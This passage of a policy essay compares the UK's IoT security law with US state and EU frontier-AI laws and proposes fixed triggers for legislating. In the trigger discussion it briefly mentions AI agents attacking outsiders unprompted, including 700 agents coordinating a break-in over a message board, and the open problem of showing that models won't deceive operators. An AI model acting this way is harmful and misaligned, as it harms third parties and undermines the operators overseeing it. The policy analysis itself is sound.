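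DCMS attributed the low uptake to incentives. A hijacked camera mostly harms strangers, and a shopper can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one. The department considered a voluntary security label but expected only 1.8% of manufacturers to use it. It estimated the net benefit over ten years at £3.7 million for the label and £6.8 billion for a legal minimum standard. The second figure depends on assuming the standard would halve the cybercrimes involved. Even so, the lowest estimate for the law, £379 million, was well above the highest for the label, £140 million.

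The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 gave ministers the power to set requirements, and in 2023 they used it to make regulations based on the three priority guidelines. Only the password rule changes how a company builds its products. The second rule requires companies to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when people who report one will hear back. The third guideline became a duty to disclose how long updates will last, so a company that promises very little can still comply. The other ten guidelines stayed voluntary. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), an independent review of the government's figures, put the cost to business at £21.8 million a year.

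The government tried the voluntary code for seven months before James's speech, then took almost exactly five years to replace it. Parliament did not receive the bill until November 2021, and the rules took effect on 29 April 2024.

Compliance was still patchy when the rules began. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for DSIT, the department that took over the policy, surveyed 33 manufacturers shortly before the start date. Of these, 58% had a public contact for all their products, 52% met the password rule and 27% published update periods. The true figures were probably lower, because some companies declined to take part for fear of revealing that they didn't comply.

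The law seems to have helped. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) found that the share of manufacturers with a reporting policy rose from 24% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 and 41% in 2025. The sample changes every year and covers companies around the world, so it doesn't measure compliance in Britain. But at three British retailers, every popular manufacturer in the sample had a policy.

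Ministers also had an easier subject to regulate than frontier AI. It was well known that default passwords let attackers in and that removing them would keep some out. Manufacturers told DSIT that the requirements were mostly straightforward.

### Company safety frameworks become law

California first tried a more demanding law on frontier AI, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, builds on the safety frameworks that companies had developed themselves. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The EU worked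 in the opposite order, passing a law with broad duties and then publishing a voluntary code in July 2025 that explains how to meet them.

| Law | Main requirements | Conduct or disclosure | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the framework | Since 1 January 2026 |
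| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus risk summaries for the state and yearly outside audits | The same, with a check on compliance | From 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code for general-purpose models | For the most capable models: assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Conduct, in broad terms | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

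The American laws cover very few companies. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold for its audits. It also requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

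None of the three state laws sets a required level of safety for models, so a developer can write a framework that commits it to little and comply with it fully. California's legislators recognised this limit in *California SB 53* (2025), where they state their intent to create more transparency but add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". The EU goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks whether or not they sign the code. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act.

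The American penalties are small. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of revenue. The 4% maximum in Britain's device law would be $20 million.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly claim these laws as a success, because companies' own safety frameworks gave legislators a working example to copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states share one core template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish frameworks. SB 53 took effect 28 months after Anthropic published its first framework, less than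 half the time Britain needed for its devices. The laws were also easy for companies to accept because they mostly required what companies already did. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Critics see the same laws as proof that promises were not enough, since legislators had to add fines, deadlines for reporting incidents and, in Illinois, an audit requirement. By June 2026 OpenAI itself was arguing that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments".

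The critics are right about compliance, and the supporters are right that voluntary practice gave legislators a text, though it was mostly a format for a document. Britain's code identified a precaution that blocked a known attack, and ministers made it binding because too many companies ignored it. The American states required a practice that most leading developers had already adopted, so their laws were easier to pass but change less of what developers do.

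### The federal choice in December 2026

Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI in early December, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first.

The FRONTIER Act is the furthest developed. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. They introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any issue. That version required independent audits and transparency reports. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers may find it hard to predict what would get a model blocked.

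Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

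Requiring approval for every advanced model skips the lower levels of Braithwaite's pyramid, because it treats a careful developer like a careless one. But responsive regulation works only if the regulator gets a second chance. A warning letter can't undo the harm after a developer has published the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons. As in the earlier break-even example, irreversible harm justifies acting at a lower probability of danger. The case for approval is therefore stronger for a model that the developer can't recall than for a chatbot that the developer can switch off.

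OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the parts that the three state laws share and then override state laws on the same risks. Once CAISI (now CAISSI) had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The blueprint also opposes blanket safe harbours for severe harms.

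*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, objects to the order of these steps. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods, and until then neither the states nor the federal government might have a working law. The deadline also means that CAISI's budget would limit how strong the evaluation could be. Khan contrasts the blueprint with a plan that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

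Whether to override state law has been the most divisive question. A single national law would save companies from following 50 state laws, and AI risks cross state borders. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

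Steinhauser's test is good, and OpenAI's plan could meet it if Congress delayed the override until the federal system was working. The complaint about conflicting state laws is weak for now, since the three laws on frontier AI are so similar. By December, opponents of an override were in a stronger position, and none of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws.

Congress could also build on the September accord, which acknowledges that its steps may later become law. But legislators would have to decide for themselves what the auditors must find.

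Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on principles for AI before Britain introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and the government will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027.

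An international agreement would ease the worry that a careful country will fall behind. But Britain regulated connected devices without waiting for one. It passed what it calls the world's first such law, and the EU and Australia adopted similar requirements. Britain has less influence over frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are American and could withhold a model from British customers. Still, if negotiations take several years and Britain has no bill ready, developers who ignore its guidance will face no credible threat of legislation during that time.

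### Triggers fixed in advance

A government can make its threat to legislate more credible by announcing, when it publishes guidance, what would lead it to do so. The table gives four possible triggers, each leading to a limited first step. The numbers are invented.

| Trigger | First step | What it would have signalled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 80% of frontier developers show that they follow a key recommendation within 18 months | Require every developer to disclose whether it does | Act on the security of model weights |
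| An AI system attacks or seriously harms outsiders without instructions to do so | Require incident reports and publish a draft rule on containment | Act after the Hugging Face break-in |
| A developer refuses a government test and doesn't change its mind within 60 days | Make the test compulsory for similar models | Investigate, since the refusals had different causes |
| Independent studies agree that a precaution works at a reasonable cost | Make the precaution binding | Act on basic security, but wait on alignment tests |

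The evidence on whether companies follow voluntary guidance comes from the scoring of the 2023 White House commitments, which covers conduct only up to the end of 2024. Most companies had shown no evidence of protecting their model weights, but they may have done so without disclosing it, so the first step should be to require disclosure. If low uptake had been the trigger for legislation, states would probably not have required companies to publish safety frameworks, which is the practice they made binding.

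A government has to decide beforehand what counts as a serious incident. An attack on a company by 700 agents clearly does, but a case like the British institute's July test, in which no harm resulted, is harder to classify. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the United States still had not settled which incidents it covers.

Governments also need to consider why a company has refused a test before they respond with a law. Meta had not agreed to American testing by June, and a 60-day limit would have given it a reason to hurry. But Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute after a request from the White House. A British law against Anthropic would have punished the company for a decision that came largely from another government.

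Only the last trigger indicates what a rule should contain. By 2026 there was good evidence for ordinary security measures, such as installing updates promptly and limiting access to important files. There was no comparable evidence for any method of showing that a model won't deceive its operators, and pre-release tests had become less reliable. A legislature could therefore have required the security measures while continuing to fund research on the tests.

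Companies can game any of these triggers. If the government counts published policies, companies will publish them, whether or not they are adequate. In the device study by Panesar and colleagues, 41% of manufacturers had a way to report flaws, but only 28% also gave the timelines that British law requires. A developer could also accept a government test but give the testers too little time, or describe a serious incident as minor. A government can reduce gaming by counting only evidence that an outsider has checked and by protecting employees who report what their company left out.

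Triggers may also lead to hasty laws. If one alarming incident automatically produces a law, legislators will write it while alarm is high, and it may address the last accident instead of the most likely next one. A government can reduce this risk by publishing the draft rule together with the guidance, before the matter is urgent. Companies would then know what rule they were trying to avoid, as metal finishers did when the EPA proposed its wastewater limits.

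Even a well-designed trigger shouldn't create law automatically. Braithwaite considers it more fundamental for a regulator to listen and respond flexibly than to follow the pyramid, and no one writing a list of triggers in 2024 would have anticipated agents using a message board to plan a break-in. A safer trigger would require ministers to decide within, say, 90 days whether to act, and to publish their reasons even if they decline.

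None of this helps much if the law then takes five years. In the device case, most of the delay came before the 2022 Act passed. Once ministers had the power to set requirements, they needed less than 17 months to write the regulations, get Parliament's approval and bring them into force. A legislature could pass a similar Act for frontier AI now, limit it to a few named subjects such as weight security and incident reporting, and leave the power unused while voluntary guidance works. Opponents would reasonably worry about giving ministers so much discretion. A legislative vote on each new requirement and an expiry date for the power would partly address this concern.
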